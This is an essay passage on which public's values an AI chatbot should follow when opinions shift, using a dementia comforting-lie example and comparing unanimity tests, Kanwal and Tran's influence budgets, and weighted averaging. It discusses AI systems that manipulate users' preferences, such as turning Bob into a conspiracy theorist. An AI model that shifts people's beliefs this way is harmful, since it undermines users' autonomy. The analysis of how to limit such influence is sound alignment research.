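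So people's support for a procedure depends on its outcome. In the dementia case, whichever side lost would probably think less of the assembly. The result for AI decision-makers is also a warning to any company that hopes to save money by simulating the deliberation with chatbots. But the procedures in the survey were imagined, and people might react differently to a real one they could follow.

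### Can a company use only what everyone accepts?

If each target has faults, it might seem safest to follow only the judgments that several share. The company then wouldn't need to decide which public has the best claim, but it would need results from at least two targets and would have to decide beforehand how much agreement is enough. Today's public and the earlier one presumably both reject mocking the father for his confusion, so the chatbot can reject it too.

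Comparing more answers can also reveal agreement that a company would miss if it compared only the truthful answer with the comforting one. A third answer might advise the daughter to say, "You must miss her. Tell me how you met." This neither lies nor announces the death again, and large majorities of both publics might accept it.

On harder questions, the requirement can leave the AI with nothing to say. In Carroll and colleagues' version, ParetoUD, a policy qualifies only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. The system then picks a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one version of the person without making things worse for another. Bob's natural self rejects any policy that shows him conspiracies, so only inaction remains. Conspiracy-theorist Bob scores inaction at −100 a step, but it still qualifies because the test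 only compares it with itself.

Each extra standpoint can only shorten the list of permitted actions. If six targets each independently accepted 80% of possible answers, all six would accept only about 26%. The views of real publics overlap a good deal, so the true figure would be higher. Counting every view that a person *could* come to hold is more troubling, because a view that only manipulation would produce can then rule out an action.

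Doing nothing also affects the daughter. Her father will ask about his wife again tonight, and if the chatbot won't help, she may ask a less careful one. Carroll and colleagues accept that their test can be too conservative. They suggest that when no action is clearly good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That may be sensible for a system that can only convert Bob or leave him alone, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because nearly everyone wants it to do something.

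### Limiting influence without unanimity

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply directly to this analysis. They agree that people's preferences change and that AI systems take part in the change, but they think that a requirement of unanimity makes alignment trivial. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against each other.
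- The person should endorse the result when looking back.
- It should change the person's preferences only within set limits.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep the person's options open.

The constraint on factual error distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores alone could not do. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist gives him false beliefs, while nudging Diana to exercise needn't involve any. In the dementia case, the constraint would allow a chatbot to describe a real study about grief accurately but not to invent one. Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint only to facts, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that persuades people by moral argument alone.

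They measure endorsement by the person's final preferences, so Bob would endorse his conversion once it had happened. The other constraints have to stop the system before it converts him.

The limit on influence applies to the gap between people's expected preferences under the system and their expected preferences under a baseline policy. The gap must stay below a ceiling at every step, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget. Suppose the dementia example has a ceiling of 20 points and a budget of 30, and the gap is 5 points after one year, 11 after two and 17 after three. The gap stays below the ceiling each year, but the sum reaches 33 in the third year, so the chatbot exceeds its budget.

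Under this arithmetic, a permanent 5-point change would use up 5 points of the budget every year and exhaust it after six years, even if nobody changed their mind after the first year and everyone was glad of the change. Kanwal and Tran describe the ceiling as a limit on speed, but as written, it limits the distance from the baseline. A speed limit would compare each year's gap with the previous year's.

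Kanwal and Tran allow baselines other than a world without intervention. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor. A company could similarly compare its chatbot's effect with that of talking to an experienced nurse. If nurses would have moved the public by 12 of the 17 points, only 5 would count as unusual influence. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when existing preferences contain serious harm, as with discrimination or addiction. In those cases, limiting influence would protect views that deserve to change.

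Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of the budget, the baseline or how to measure preferences, and they present their five constraints as one possible set. A company that used their framework would still have to judge how much influence is too much, though it would at least have to state its limit as a number.

Averaging is another way to avoid a veto. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in a 2019 book that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves. The paper points out that an assistant trained only on old preferences gives all the weight to past selves.

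Pettigrew's proposal concerns one person's decisions, but a company could apply it to the public. If the company averages only the earlier public's views and today's, the result falls below 50% once the earlier public gets more than about 41% of the weight. If it adds a future public and weights all three equally, the result is 54% if it forecasts that 65% will approve, and about 47% if it forecasts 45%. Whether the average shows majority approval therefore depends on the weights and the forecast, and the company's own chatbot may determine whether the forecast comes true.

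### Should the target depend on the task?

If the daughter asks the chatbot what most people think about comforting lies, the correct reply is that 57% of adults approve. It would be false to give the 40% figure without its date, however much the company distrusts the change. A chatbot reporting public opinion should report what the current public thinks, unless the user asks about a different public.

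If she asks what she *should* do, a survey result alone doesn't answer her question. The disagreement between the targets is a reason for the chatbot to explain the considerations on both sides without presenting either as settled. A good deliberation would help because it produces reasons as well as a percentage. Her father's character also matters, and members of the public know nothing about it.

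Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 written descriptions of how AI should behave and found that people often distinguished what it should do by default from what it should do on request. A chatbot could set out the disagreement by default and recommend an answer only when the daughter asks for one. Raters can't express that distinction by comparing two finished answers, so a company that wanted to follow it would need to ask them differently.

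A general instruction to be truthful would not settle much either. Truthfulness was the most popular value in those descriptions, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some even wanted unpopular views.

Limiting a system's influence calls for another target. The company needs a baseline to measure change against, whether or not the baseline view is morally better. Today's public won't work for this. If the company allowed its chatbot to move opinion by no more than 2 points a year, and measured each year from the one before, the public could move 17 points in under nine years without the chatbot ever exceeding the limit. An old survey, or an estimate of what the public would think without AI, would show the full 17-point change.

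Kanwal and Tran argue that the limit should be stricter for systems with more influence, so a recipe assistant needs less scrutiny than a chatbot that remembers its users and advises half the country. A company can therefore use the same chatbot to report today's opinion, advise from reasons that survived deliberation, and measure its influence against an older baseline. It would need to keep the three sets of data separate, which is difficult under the usual practice of combining all feedback into one reward score.

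### Who belongs to the public?

So far "the public" has meant a country's adults, which is also a choice. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines alignment using the principal–agent framework from economics, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal. A company that claims to follow the public's values has to say who its principals are.

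It might choose its users, since they receive the advice and often pay for it. In the example, every user is exposed, so 60% of them approve. Defining the public as users would make a heavily exposed pool of raters look perfectly representative. It would also exclude the people who avoid chatbots partly because they dislike what chatbots recommend.

Citizens are a more natural choice if moral advice affects how people treat one another, and existing surveys mostly cover national populations. But people in many countries use the same chatbot. A single average across all of them would let large countries outvote small ones on matters such as how to look after their own parents. A separate target for each country would still leave minorities within each country outvoted.

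The father is probably neither a user nor a survey respondent, although he has more at stake than anyone. Including everyone affected would mean asking people in the early stages of dementia what they would want later, and deliberately recruiting more of them than a random sample would contain. Even this doesn't settle his case, because he might have said ten years ago that nobody should ever lie to him, yet be happier today when people do. His daughter then has to choose between the earlier and later versions of him. This is the same problem as Alice's, except that AI didn't cause the change.

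Later generations have a claim too, because they may inherit whatever today's systems entrench. Nobody can survey them, and forecasting their views is circular, because the advice a chatbot gives now may shape what the public approves of in 2060. A company can't follow views that depend on its own choice, but it can make that choice easier to reverse by keeping the older survey data, recording which views its training favoured, and continuing to show users arguments for the other side.
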